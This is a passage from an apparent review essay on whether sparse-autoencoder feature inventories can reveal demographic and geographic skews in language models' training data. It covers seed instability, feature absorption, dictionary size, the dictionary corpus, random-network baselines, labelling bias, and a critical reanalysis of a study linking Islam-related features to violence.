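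The average number of co-occurrences in a relation correlated with causality at 0.82, compared with 0.66 for the frequency of subjects alone and 0.59 for objects alone. Average causality passed 0.9 at about 1,000 co-occurrences in OLMo-7B, 2,000 in GPT-J and 4,000 in OLMo-1B. Relations above the threshold had good maps even early in training, so the number of exposures seems to matter more than when they occur. Some rarer relations also had good maps, so reaching the threshold is not necessary. The threshold was four times higher in OLMo-1B than in OLMo-7B, although both were trained on versions of the same corpus.

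Merullo and colleagues then reversed the inference by training a random forest, a regression method that averages many decision trees, to estimate how often a term occurred in the training data. They compared inputs describing how well the linear map worked with inputs containing only the language model's confidence in the right answer and its accuracy. The regression's training examples excluded the relation being tested. Within OLMo-7B, about 70 per cent of the estimates of object frequency were within a factor of ten of the true value. The mean error was 2.1 on a natural-log scale (a factor of about 8), compared with 4.2 (a factor of about 67) using confidence and accuracy alone.

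The test most relevant to an audit was to fit the regression on one model and apply it to the other, treating the second model's corpus as unknown. The table gives the percentage of estimates within a factor of ten of the true value.

| Quantity estimated | Model audited | Linear maps | Confidence and accuracy | Always guessing the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object frequency | GPT-J | 65 | 42 | 31 |
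| Object frequency | OLMo-7B | 49 | 41 | 41 |
| Subject and object together | GPT-J | 76 | 66 | 57 |
| Subject and object together | OLMo-7B | 68 | 60 | 67 |

The improvement is large for objects in GPT-J, but in the other direction it is smaller than the variation between runs. Still, this is better support for reasoning from representations to data than anything in the novel study. The researchers had real counts to compare with, and their method had to work on new relations and on a model trained on a different corpus. The method also did better than one based only on what the model could recall.

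Individual estimates varied widely in accuracy. The regression estimated about 3.0 million mentions of Australia in GPT-J's corpus, close to the true number of 3.6 million, but it estimated 975,000 mentions of the constellation Boötes, which had 2,817. Estimates for the same person also changed with the subject of the question. Princess Diana had about 27,000 mentions, and the estimate was 5,826 when the question was about Prince William's mother but 131 when it was about Prince Harry's, a 44-fold difference.

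A typical error factor of 8 would hide most of the skews that interest an auditor. If Nigeria received a third of the mentions its population would suggest, a single estimate could not reveal it. Averaging over many facts about each country would help if the errors were independent. Comparing countries within one relation might also help, and Merullo and colleagues found that relations involving countries transferred relatively well. Nobody has yet shown that these methods would make the errors small enough. Merullo and colleagues also caution that they can't make causal claims without retraining models on altered data. Frequent facts may differ from rare ones in other ways that make them easier to represent.

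### Why facts are easier than stereotypes

The evidence from linear maps concerns count skew. Association skew is harder to estimate. In the cross-model test, estimates of how often a subject and object appear together, such as "John Lennon" and "The Beatles", were barely better than guessing the average. The researchers think the task is probably too hard for the signals they had. An auditor of stereotypes would want the same kind of estimate, for example of how often "pilot" appears with "he", but the method is not ready to provide it.

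Social associations also lack the form that the method requires, in which each subject has a right answer, as each country has a capital. Models associate pilots with men, but as Merullo and colleagues point out, "pilot" doesn't lead to "man" in the way that "France" leads to "Paris". An audit of this association would compare two rates. Suppose that "pilot" occurs near "he" 9,000 times and near "she" 3,000 times. Both counts exceed the threshold for OLMo-7B, so even if the threshold applied to such pairs, checking each count against it wouldn't reveal the threefold difference.

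In their linear-map study, Merullo and colleagues also tested eight commonsense relations, such as the colour of a fruit's skin or the type of person who does a task. For these, the correlation between co-occurrence and causality fell to 0.42, partly because co-occurrence is a poor measure of how often an idea appeared in training. Text can explain what a historian does without using the words "researching history". Stereotypes are hard to count for the same reason, and often no single word expresses them. Researchers have counted how often occupations appear alongside gendered words in Dolma. Such counts would supply a ground truth for at least one kind of association, but Merullo and colleagues didn't use them.

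Even an exact count may not predict how a model handles a particular word. *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025) counted masculine and feminine forms in the training data of speech translation models and found a clear masculine skew. The overall skew influenced the models' choices, but no model closely followed the gender balance of individual terms. An auditor who tried to infer the data's gender balance from the models might get the direction of the overall skew right but the balance for terms such as "nurse" or "lawyer" wrong.

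In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) found a similar gap in text classifiers. They identified ten surface patterns associated with particular labels in MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs labelled by whether one follows from the other. They edited each pattern out of the text and checked whether the prediction changed. BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns, and RoBERTa, a related model trained on the same pairs, relied on six. The two models were pretrained on different text, which may explain the difference. RoBERTa might also represent the other four patterns without using them. In either case, finding that a model's predictions don't change when a pattern is removed would be weak evidence that its training data lacked the association.

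### Changing the data on purpose

A controlled experiment would change a group's share of the corpus, hold everything else constant, and compare the resulting features. Studies from 2026 include most parts of this experiment, but none appears to combine them.

*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) comes closest in its training data. For every sentence with a gendered term, it added a copy with the gender reversed, which balanced the corpus and made it about 59 per cent larger. Because extra text could itself affect the model, a control run duplicated the same number of random sentences. Bias scores rose much less with the balanced corpus than with the original, while the control reduced them only slightly. Repeated runs with different seeds gave consistent results. The experiment tracked bias scores and language ability but didn't inspect features. Training dictionaries on these models would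 be a useful next step and take fairly little extra work, since the manipulated gender balance, a sensible control and repeated runs are already in place.

In *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) did inspect features, but they varied whether the training text was real or synthetic. They trained models for five generations on text written by the previous generation, and trained matched models on the same amount of real text. A feature dictionary from the original model fitted the models trained on synthetic text less and less well. In Pythia-160M, training the dictionary further mostly restored its reconstruction of the activations. The performance of classifiers that could use all the features also recovered, but that of classifiers limited to the best one, two or five did not. The information was still present but had spread over more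 features. Results for Gemma 2 were more mixed.

This finding complicates audits because the kind of text in a corpus can make individual features less distinct without removing the underlying information from the model. If most of the text about one region were machine-written, its features might look weaker than another region's even if both were mentioned equally often.

The clearest test with a known association skew used image classifiers. In *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026) used three training sets with a built-in correlation of 0.95 between the label and an irrelevant cue. The cue was colour for handwritten digits, background for birds, and gender for blond hair. They used matrix factorisation, a simpler relative of a sparse autoencoder, to split the models' activations into eight or ten concept vectors, then checked whether any vector matched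 the cue.

The method reliably recovered the cue for digits and birds. The digit experiments also included models trained without the correlation, and these had no separate direction for colour. In the biased models, the colour direction appeared across several sets of audit images, including one in which colour no longer matched the digit. The result therefore seems to reflect the model's training data and not just the images used to extract the concepts. The Claude and Austen studies could not distinguish between the two.

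Gender was much harder to recover. For birds, the flagged concepts had a mean correlation of 0.39 with the background, against 0.15 for other pairs of concepts and cues. For gender, the figures were 0.16 and 0.12, and no concept exceeded 0.4. Vitry and colleagues suggest that their factorisation struggles with such a high-level attribute, and that the small number of blond people in the sample may also have contributed. The method did worst on the only cue relevant to a demographic audit. Classifiers are also a favourable case, because the cue directly helps them predict the label. A language model predicts every next word, so a stereotype gives it only a small and occasional advantage.

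Sparse autoencoders tend to blend concepts that often occur together, so a feature for Lagos might also partly represent fraud. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) observed such blending in artificial activations with known underlying features. When two features tended to occur apart, the autoencoder mixed a negative amount of one into its direction for the other. The correlations in these experiments were in the samples used to train the autoencoder, so if an auditor used blending to look for association skew in a real model, the blending could come from the text the auditor chose for training the autoencoder.

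A proper test would need a corpus with reliable entity counts. *LMEnt* (2025) provides one, with 3.6 billion tokens and about 400 million marked mentions of 7.3 million entities. Researchers could take two copies, replace nine-tenths of the passages about African cities in one with neutral text, and train several models on each. They would then train every model's dictionary on the same collection of text. If the models trained on the altered copy had fewer features for African cities, the inventories would reflect the models' training text. If the number of features stayed the same, the text used to train the dictionaries would be the more likely source. To test for association skew, researchers could make the two copies mention Lagos equally often but vary how many of those passages concern fraud.

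The comparison would be informative for cities whose names occur often enough to get a feature before the thinning but not after it, such as a city that goes from 20,000 mentions to 2,000. By the one-over-N rule, a name must occur about 3,600 times in 3.6 billion tokens to get a feature in a dictionary with a million live features. *LMEnt* lists only about 13,000 entities with more than 1,000 hyperlinked mentions, though counting unlinked mentions would raise the totals. Most African cities would probably lack a feature in both copies, so the comparison would show nothing about them.

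## Experiments that change the dictionary while the model stays fixed

Retraining a dictionary does not change the text that the model learned from. If two dictionaries for the same model give different inventories, the difference comes from chance or from the auditor's choices, and the auditor has to treat it as measurement error. This error can come from the random seed, the size and design of the dictionary, the dictionary corpus, and the language model that writes the labels.

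### Random seeds

*Position* argues that researchers should routinely report how well dictionaries agree when only the random seed, which sets their starting weights, differs. It proposes this score for two dictionaries of M features:

consistency = (1/M) Σᵢ |cos(aᵢ, a′ᵢ)|

Here aᵢ is the direction of feature i in one dictionary and a′ᵢ is the direction of its partner in the other. Each feature has exactly one partner, and an algorithm chooses the pairing that maximizes the total. A score of 1 means both dictionaries contain the same directions, perhaps in a different order.

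*Position* reports a consistency of about 0.80 on Pythia-160M for TopK dictionaries with 16,384 units. Agreement depended strongly on how often a feature activated.

| Activations per million tokens | Features | Mean similarity to partner |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4 to 54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54 to 1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200 to 26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700 to 592,200 | 33 | 0.96 |

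A feature for a country named ten times per million tokens would belong in the second row. The standard deviation in that row is 0.30, so some of these features recur almost exactly and others have no real counterpart. Poorly matched features also get different labels. A language model rated how alike the labels of paired features were on a scale of 1 to 10. The average was 8.3 for pairs with a similarity above 0.58 and 3.3 for pairs with a similarity between 0.19 and 0.34.

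*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* reports that one run on Pythia-160M produced a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The feature paired with it in a second run responded to characters inside longer words. An auditor with only the second dictionary would probably not have found the country feature. Extra runs help slowly, and with nine dictionaries about 35 per cent of the features in each still had no match in any of the others. The study's evidence on frequency is more mixed than the table above. The rarest features tended to appear in only one run, but many unmatched features fired more often than those that all the runs shared.

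The two papers also disagree about dictionary design. *Position* found TopK dictionaries among the most consistent, while the other study found them less consistent than the older design, which uses a sparsity penalty. *Position* tuned each design for consistency before comparing them, which may explain the difference.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) trained 96 dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and estimated each feature's probability of reappearing in another run. The mean probability was about 0.75, but few features were close to it. Many recurred in nearly every run, and a smaller group recurred in almost none. The unstable features contributed little to reconstruction, and their labels mostly described word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. Together they covered much the same region of activation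 space in every run, so the random seed seems to affect how a dictionary divides that region more than what information it captures.

This is fairly reassuring for an audit of nationalities, since few of the unstable features seem to concern anything social. But even the unstable features activated about 1,800 times per million tokens on average, far more often than most country names occur, so the result may not hold for features as rare as those for small countries.

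Changing the seed can also change a group's total by a large proportion when the group has few candidate names. Suppose that each of 200 American cities has a 90 per cent chance of getting a feature in any run, and each of ten Malawian cities has a 30 per cent chance, all independently. The American total will nearly always be between 170 and 190. The Malawian total averages 3, but about one run in eight gives 1 and about one in ten gives 5. Two auditors using the same model and the same dictionary corpus could therefore report ratios of roughly 180 to 1 and 36 to 1.

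Averaging over several runs would reduce this noise, but it would require training several dictionaries. Gerasimov and colleagues instead pooled the features from several runs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new dictionary from the features most likely to reappear. After brief further training, it reconstructed the activations almost as well as an ordinary dictionary and consisted mostly of stable features. This is good evidence that the method improves stability, but the method could hurt an audit of small groups because the features it discards tend to be rarer.

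Very small dictionaries are even more stable. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) retrained a dictionary of 15 units five times and matched 93 per cent of the features between runs, but 15 features are too few to give each country its own.

Some evidence suggests that overall results are steadier than individual features. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) repeated its experiments with three seeds and got nearly identical results, although the features differed. Those experiments measured how models handle unfamiliar inputs, such as text with typos, so it's unclear whether counts of features per region would be equally steady.

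### Agreement about when features activate

An inventory also records how often each feature activates, which can differ between two dictionaries with the same directions. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, call an autoencoder identifiable if independent training runs give nearly the same dictionary and nearly the same feature activations, apart from the order and sign of the features. They prove that a matching dictionary doesn't guarantee matching feature activations. For some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct the model's activations equally well while using different features on some inputs.

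To measure this, they paired up the features of two dictionaries and compared the sets S and S′ that were active on the same token:

overlap = |S ∩ S′| / |S ∪ S′|

On Pythia-160M, ordinary TopK dictionaries had a consistency of 0.81 but an overlap of only 0.40. Each dictionary used 40 features per token, so about 23 were shared. An auditor could therefore find a feature for Nigeria in two runs but measure different firing rates for it.

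Nelson and colleagues tested three changes, adding each to the one before. Allowing negative activations raised the overlap on Pythia to 0.63, or about 31 features in 40. Penalizing features that are too similar when active together lowered it to 0.53. An encoder that refines its answer over several steps reduced it to 0.38, below the original figure, although the same encoder had reached 0.997 on the simpler of two artificial datasets. On an image model, negative activations made almost no difference. Allowing negative activations is therefore promising for language models, but it also changes what an auditor would be counting. One feature might represent "male" when positive and "female" when negative, where an ordinary dictionary would list two features.

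### A country feature that misses one country

The penalty on activity directly causes some errors. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) showed that a general feature can stop firing on cases that a more specific feature has taken over. This "feature absorption" arises when one concept implies another, as "Nigeria" implies "African country".

Suppose a model represents "African country" and "Nigeria" by perpendicular unit vectors c and n. Its activation is c + n for Nigeria and c for Malawi, which is too rare to have its own direction in the dictionary. If the dictionary has one feature for c and one for n, both are active at strength 1 on Nigeria, and the sparsity penalty is 2λ. If the Nigeria feature points along (c + n)/√2 instead, it can reconstruct the activation equally well by itself at strength √2, and the penalty falls to about 1.41λ.

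For this to work, the country feature must be zero on Nigeria. The encoder can achieve this by measuring the activation along c − n instead of c, which gives 1 for Malawi and 0 for Nigeria. Training therefore favours a feature that appears to represent "African countries" but activates on all of them except Nigeria.

An auditor who used this feature's firing rate to estimate how often some text mentions African countries would leave out Nigeria. The most frequently mentioned countries are the most likely to have their own features, so absorption could remove them from the estimate first. The general feature's display texts would then be about less-mentioned countries, and the auditor might mistake that for a property of the data.

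The countries here are an illustration, and the documented cases involve spelling. In a Gemma Scope dictionary, Chanin and colleagues found a feature for words beginning with "s" that fired on most such words but not on "short". A separate feature for "short" fired instead. When they removed the "begins with s" component from the "short" feature, that feature no longer had a significant effect on the model's ability to name the first letter, so the component was responsible for the effect. They found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds released by other researchers, and more of it in dictionaries that were wider or had fewer active features per token. Their measure probably underestimates absorption because it counts only cases where the main feature is completely inactive and one other feature clearly dominates.

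The results are more hopeful in Peng and colleagues' embedding models, where the general feature returned in the largest dictionaries. An auditor probably can't count on larger dictionaries to fix this in a language model, because absorption in Gemma Scope was still increasing between 16,000 and 65,000 units. A more practical precaution is to use a classifier trained on labelled examples to find the group of features that together identify African countries. This recovers concepts that have only split in two, but Chanin and colleagues still found absorbed cases after doing it. A classifier on the model's full activations beat the best single feature in every dictionary, but using one means giving up the inventory.

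### Wider dictionaries and missed mentions

Absorption is one reason a feature can miss examples of its own subject. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured how often features miss such examples, whatever the cause. For each feature, they showed a language model 15 passages that activate it, asked for ten similar ones, and recorded the share of new passages that also activated it. In Gemma Scope, this share, called sensitivity, averaged 0.92 to 0.94 in dictionaries of 65,000 units and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million.

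A feature could fail to activate because the new passages are poor imitations, so the researchers had people judge them without knowing where they came from. People rated 79 per cent of the passages that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83 per cent of the passages that had activated it. The two rates are close, so poor imitation does not seem to explain the misses.

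A feature can have a good label and still miss many relevant passages. Among 1,347 features whose labels scored at least 0.9, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new passages. If a feature for Ghana caught 90 per cent of mentions and one for Togo caught 45 per cent, an audit would count twice as many mentions of Ghana even if the two countries were mentioned equally often. An auditor could correct for this by dividing each count by the feature's sensitivity (the share of mentions it catches), provided that false alarms were rare.

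That correction is least available for rare features, where an audit needs it most. Tian and colleagues excluded features with fewer than 15 examples in 2 million tokens, and features that stopped firing when they shortened the example passages. Together these filters removed 79 per cent of the features in the million-unit dictionaries. They would probably have removed a feature for a country named five times per million tokens.

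Allowing more active features per token raised sensitivity, just as it reduced absorption. But in the seed experiments on Pythia-160M, it also reduced the overlap between runs. An auditor who raises this number so that features activate on more of the text about their subject may therefore get an inventory that is harder to reproduce.

### No natural size

The problems with wide dictionaries would matter less if one size were correct. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* tested whether dictionaries converge on a canonical set of features, meaning one that is unique, complete and impossible to break down further. It inserted features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones for GPT-2 and Gemma 2. Some features improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary had been missing information, while others largely repeated what it already had.

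Besides adding detail, larger dictionaries often combined simpler features into one. A feature for Einstein, for example, decomposed into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. The paper illustrates why with three colours and three shapes. Six features, one for each colour and each shape, can describe every coloured shape with two active at a time. Nine features, one for each combination, need only one active at a time, so the sparsity penalty favours them when the dictionary is large enough.

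The same arithmetic applies to three nationalities and three occupations, where it affects association skew. A large dictionary could contain a feature for Nigerian nurses even if the corpus mentioned nurses of all three nationalities equally often. The auditor would need to know whether the dictionary also had features for the other eight combinations. If it did, the feature for Nigerian nurses would be no evidence of a stereotype. Even if some were missing, the seed or the frequency threshold could be the cause.

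In *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs*, Hatua, Cano and Subudhi (November 2026) show that models respond differently to a larger dictionary. They taught four models the same set of facts about invented authors. They then trained dictionaries with about 4,000 to 64,000 units on every layer, found the features most specific to one author, and suppressed them. They measured selectivity by dividing the damage to the model's predictions about that author by the damage to its predictions about the others.

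| Dictionary size | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 Medium | GPT-2 Large | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 1.1 | 3.1 |
| 8,000 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 1.1 | 3.6 |
| 16,000 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| 64,000 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 5.5 | 6.1 |

With a dictionary of 8,000 units, suppressing the chosen features in GPT-2 Large hurt its predictions about all the authors almost equally. With 16,000 units, the harm fell mainly on the intended author. An auditor using the smaller dictionary could easily have concluded that the model had no distinct representation of that person. In GPT-2 Small, dictionary size made little difference. Text about the authors can't explain this contrast, because all four models learned from the same profiles. Hatua and colleagues didn't count features for any group, so the sweep doesn't show how dictionary size would change a comparison between, say, Nigeria and Canada.

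The design of the dictionary can matter as much as its size. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated activations from 3,200 known concepts and trained dictionaries of four designs on them, each with 3,200 units. When the concepts varied widely in frequency, the TopK design recovered 43 per cent of them. The other three, including the JumpReLU design used in Gemma Scope, recovered 7 to 9 per cent, almost all of them among the most common concepts. All four explained about 71 per cent of the variation in the activations, so an auditor relying on this usual measure of quality would have missed the difference. The test was harsh, with 3,200 concepts packed into 100 dimensions, and the exact percentages probably don't carry over to language models. Still, coverage differed fivefold on identical data, which is a good reason never to compare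 inventories made with different designs.

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* recommends trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. This is sensible when the task has a right answer to check against, but an auditor usually has none. An auditor who chose the size after seeing the results could easily find whatever skew they expected. It would be safer to fix the sizes in advance and report a gap only if it appears at all of them.

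### The dictionary corpus

The dictionary corpus shapes the features, and some researchers have used this on purpose. In 2024, Anthropic researchers reported that adding extra biology text to a dictionary corpus produced more features about biology, and more detailed ones. Jacob Drori found the same with text related to safety. Muhamed, Diab and Smith developed the idea into a method, also in 2024, by training specialised autoencoders on text selected from a single subdomain so that its rare concepts would get features. O'Neill and colleagues followed in 2025 with their medical dictionaries for Gemma 2.

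This remedy helps someone who wants to know how a model represents a rare subject. But it can't correct a count of features, because the extra features would result from the auditor's choice of text.

A small experiment used Wikipedia articles to test the effect for two groups of people. The experimenter searched for "inuit" and "american", kept equal numbers of articles, and shortened the American ones until the two collections differed in length by fewer than ten characters. For each of two very small models, DistilGPT2 (roughly 82 million parameters) and GPT-Neo-125M (roughly 125 million), the experimenter trained one dictionary on each collection and a third on both together.

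The dictionaries gave different inventories of the same model. The experimenter listed the 20 words that activated each feature most and counted how many of them contained each search term. For both terms, the combined dictionary's count fell between those of the two separate dictionaries. The number of features on most broader themes also tended to fall in between. The experimenter concluded that a dictionary trained on the combined texts divides its features between them instead of including both separate sets, and suggested that dictionaries may be overfitting to their own training text.

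The first conclusion follows partly from the design. All three dictionaries had the same number of units, about 3,000, so the combined one had no room for both sets of features. Each dictionary's top words also came from its own training text, so the display texts changed along with the training corpus. The experiment would have been more informative if it had run all three dictionaries on one common collection after training, and used several seeds to measure how much the counts vary by chance. It still supports the modest claim that an auditor's choice of text can change which group an inventory seems to favour.

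The natural remedy is to give every group the same amount of text in the dictionary corpus and to use that corpus for every model being compared. The auditor's text could then no longer cause differences between models. But every group would also tend to land on the same side of the frequency threshold, so a difference between groups within one model might disappear even if that model's training data were badly skewed.

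### Networks that have learned nothing

Auditing a network with no training data is the most direct way to find out how much of an inventory comes from the dictionary corpus. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers and trained sparse autoencoders on the resulting activations. They labelled a sample of features and scored the labels with Paulo and colleagues' method. In many settings, especially with larger models, the labels scored about as well as those for the trained model.

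One explanation is that text is itself sparse, because any given word is absent from most passages, and a random network still gives the same word a similar activation each time it occurs. When Heap and colleagues instead gave each occurrence of a word a fresh random vector, the label scores dropped to near chance.

This is more damaging for a data audit than it might be for other uses. A dictionary for a random network could well have a feature for the word "Kenya" if it appeared often enough in the corpus used to train the dictionary. The label would be accurate, but the feature would provide no information about the network's training data, because the network was never trained.

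Heap and colleagues also found a difference that does not show up in the label scores. Features of random networks mostly responded to one or a few words. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of words, as one would expect if they represented something more abstract. A feature that fires on Nairobi, Mombasa and the Rift Valley is therefore better evidence of learning than one that fires only on "Kenya". Many of the features in a list of countries and cities probably respond to only one or a few words.

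Bricken and colleagues had found that label scores clearly separated trained from random networks with a single layer, and Heap and colleagues also saw larger gaps in their smallest models. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched for readable features in randomised versions of three modern models. A search without preset concepts found one candidate in 600 attempts, and its top words had nothing in common. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because the study looked at the models' raw dimensions without an autoencoder, and an autoencoder may be what makes the structure of the text visible in a random network.

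Korznikov and colleagues ran the reverse test, with a trained model and a partly random dictionary. They forced each feature's direction to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point and let the rest of the autoencoder learn. The labels scored 0.88, against 0.90 for a normal dictionary. This small gap is weaker evidence against learned directions than it may seem, because a direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to an unrelated direction, which leaves plenty of room for learning. When they froze the directions completely, reconstruction was much worse, with explained variance of 0.58 compared with 0.85 for a fully trained dictionary of the same design.

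A stricter test of the labels can expose features that fire on almost anything. *SAE-Audit* (2026), a study of clinical-trial documents, scored each feature on passages that a language model wrote to match a different feature's name. Autoencoder features scored 2 to 4 per cent on these mismatched passages, while neurons and random directions scored 36 to 66 per cent, so the autoencoder's features are much more selective. The test would not flag a "Kenya" feature in a random network, because that feature is also perfectly selective.

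A better safeguard is to run the audit twice, once on the model and once on a copy with random weights, using the same dictionary corpus and labelling model. If both inventories contain fifteen times as many features for American cities as for African ones, the auditor has learned about the dictionary corpus. Only a difference between the inventories could reflect the model's training. Heap and colleagues recommend using random baselines routinely, and they should be compulsory for a data audit.

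### Which groups get a label

In the Wikipedia experiment, GPT-3.5 Turbo named each feature from its top 20 words, and GPT-4 Turbo then sorted the names into broader categories. The final list had a category called "inuit" but not one for "american", although both words appeared among the features' top words. An auditor who read only the labels would have concluded that the dictionaries had features for Inuit but none for Americans.

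The experimenter hypothesizes that the labelling models treat the majority group as the default. They would label a feature for Inuit culture "Inuit culture" but one for American culture just "culture", much as people may say "nurse" for a woman and "male nurse" for a man. The data can't confirm this, because the output recorded only how many features fell into each category, so nobody can check whether the features labelled "culture" were about America.

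Another possible explanation is that a search for "inuit" returns articles mostly about Inuit, whereas a search for "american" can return articles about films, wars or baseball. A fair labeller might sort most of the American features under those subjects. The experimenter also put both groups' names into the same short sentence about history and culture and ran it through a Gemma Scope dictionary. "Inuit" activated 698 features and "Americans" 685, which gives no sign that the dictionary itself favours either group. But this test used a single sentence and a different model, and it didn't test the labels.

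If the hypothesis is right, an audit of labels would tend to make minorities look better represented than they are, the opposite of the error most auditors would watch for. The bias would also be hard to detect with ordinary label scores, because "culture" correctly describes passages about American culture and would probably distinguish them quite well from random text. Tian and colleagues noticed a related weakness when they gave their text-writing model the automatic labels along with the example passages. The new passages then activated the features less often, apparently because some labels were too general.

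Their remedy was to work from the passages instead of the labels, and an auditor could do the same by searching for features with a fixed list of names for each group. For example, the auditor could take equal numbers of sentences about Inuit and American people and record which features activate, whatever their labels. A swap test would check the hypothesis. The auditor would replace the Inuit names and places in an Inuit feature's passages with American ones, then ask the same labelling model for a new label. If "Inuit hunting" became "hunting" and not "American hunting", the labelling model would be responsible, since the dictionary would not have changed.

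## Demographic and geographic features found in released models

Most auditors have to take a model as its developer released it, with a ready-made dictionary and no access to the training text. Simbeck and Mahran (2025), who also ran the study of novels, worked under these conditions in *Mechanistic Interpretability with SAEs*, which looks for religious stereotypes in five models. They used Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts dictionaries for open models and shows example texts for each feature. They report that in all five models, Islam shares more features with violence than four other religions do.

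### Religion and violence in five models

The study covered Christianity, Islam, Judaism, Buddhism and Hinduism, with 12 or 13 words for each, such as "mosque", "rabbi" and "stupa". Simbeck and Mahran put each word into a fixed sentence, for example "This is a church", and stored the 20 features that Neuronpedia returned as most active. They did the same with 12 words for violence, including "terrorist", "gun" and "massacre". For each religion they counted the features that its sentences shared with the violence sentences, then turned the count into an index:

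index = 100 × (features shared with violence) / (mean of that count over the five religions)

In Gemma-2-2B, Islam shared 45 features and the mean was 38.4, so its index is 117. The last two columns of the table, which are not in the paper, show how far each count is above the lowest count in the same model.

| Model | Islam, shared features | Other four religions | Index for Islam | Islam above the lowest | Next religion above the lowest |
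|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 45 | 36–37 | 117 | 9 | 1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22 | 17 | 122 | 5 | 0 |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | 28 | 24–27 | 110 | 4 | 3 |
| GPT-2 Small | 42 | 35–38 | 113 | 7 | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 10–11 | 109 | 2 | 1 |

Most of the shared features probably have nothing to do with religion or violence. Every sentence begins with "This is", so features for short declarative sentences would fire on all of them. The clearest sign of this is in Gemma-2-9B, where sentences about any one religion shared 16 or 17 features with each other, and the four religions other than Islam each shared 17 with the violence sentences. If those 17 features represented Judaism, the "synagogue" sentence should have shared more features with the "Torah" sentence than with the "bomb" sentence.

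Noise from the fixed sentence distorts the indices, although Simbeck and Mahran argue that it averages out because it is the same for every category. The indices are ratios, so adding 36 generic features to every count pulls them all towards 100, and an index of 117 could then conceal a large relative difference in the features that matter. Subtracting the lowest count is a crude way to remove the generic features, but it suggests that Islam has nine violence-related features in Gemma-2-2B and the others have at most one. In the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B-IT, Islam leads Judaism by one feature. The paper doesn't name the extra features, so it's unclear whether they concern terrorism, news reports or the Middle East. Running sentences such as "This is a chair" through the same dictionaries would have identified the generic features directly.

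The paper also has no baseline for chance. A simple one would be to shuffle the 64 religious words into five random groups of the same sizes, recompute the index, and repeat a few thousand times. If random groups often reached 117, the result for Islam would mean little. The paper also doesn't report how many different features each religion's sentences activate, which matters because a group with more features will share more of them with anything it is compared to.

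Islam came first in all five models, but the five results are not independent. If they were, and each religion were equally likely to lead, the same religion would lead in all five only once in 625 times. The models all received the same words, and three of them are versions of Gemma 2, so a quirk in the word lists would affect all five results. English-language news uses "Muslim" and "mosque" often, and "vihara" and "yajna" hardly ever. A fair comparison would need neutral words that are as common in the news as the Islamic ones. If "embassy" and "parliament" also shared 45 features with the violence sentences, the link would be with news rather than with Islam.

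Simbeck and Mahran report that all the religious sentences together activated 18 different features in Gemma-2-9B, yet the Islamic sentences alone share 22 with the violence sentences. These counts can't both be right as described, so they must be defined differently. Perhaps the 18 includes only features that recur across several sentences. In that case, it doesn't support the paper's conclusion that Gemma-2-9B has the most compact representation of religion.

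Another reason to doubt that conclusion is that Gemma-2-9B may look compact partly because the researchers searched less of it. The paper lists three dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B, two each for GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-9B-IT, and one each for Gemma-2-9B and Llama, but gives only one count per model. It seems to have pooled the dictionaries, since the models with one dictionary have about 7,000 to 10,000 example texts per religion and the others have 18,000 to 24,000. The number of features shared with violence also rises with the number of dictionaries, from 10–22 with one to 36–45 with three.

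The conclusion may still be true. Simbeck and Mahran cite earlier studies in which language models produced text linking Muslims with terrorism, and it would be surprising if nothing inside the models corresponded to that. The study is reasonable, if weak, evidence of an association in the models. It didn't examine any training data, and the finding in Llama depends entirely on a difference of one feature, even though a new random seed can replace many of the features that fire on a given input.

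### Whose texts mention crime

Simbeck and Mahran also searched for twelve words, such as "terrorism", "attack" and "shooting", in the example texts for each religion's features. The table gives the dictionary corpus and the percentage of texts that matched. OpenWebText is a public imitation of GPT-2's training data, and SlimPajama is a cleaned version of an earlier RedPajama collection.

| Model | Dictionary corpus | Christianity | Islam | Judaism | Buddhism | Hinduism |
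|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Pile | 1.87 | 2.02 | 1.82 | 1.73 | 1.87 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Pile | 2.77 | 2.98 | 2.75 | 2.73 | 2.68 |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | Pile | 2.44 | 3.46 | 2.20 | 2.12 | 2.65 |
| GPT-2 Small | OpenWebText | 6.43 | 6.88 | 6.74 | 6.72 | 7.13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | SlimPajama | 2.52 | 3.23 | 2.54 | 3.26 | 4.44 |

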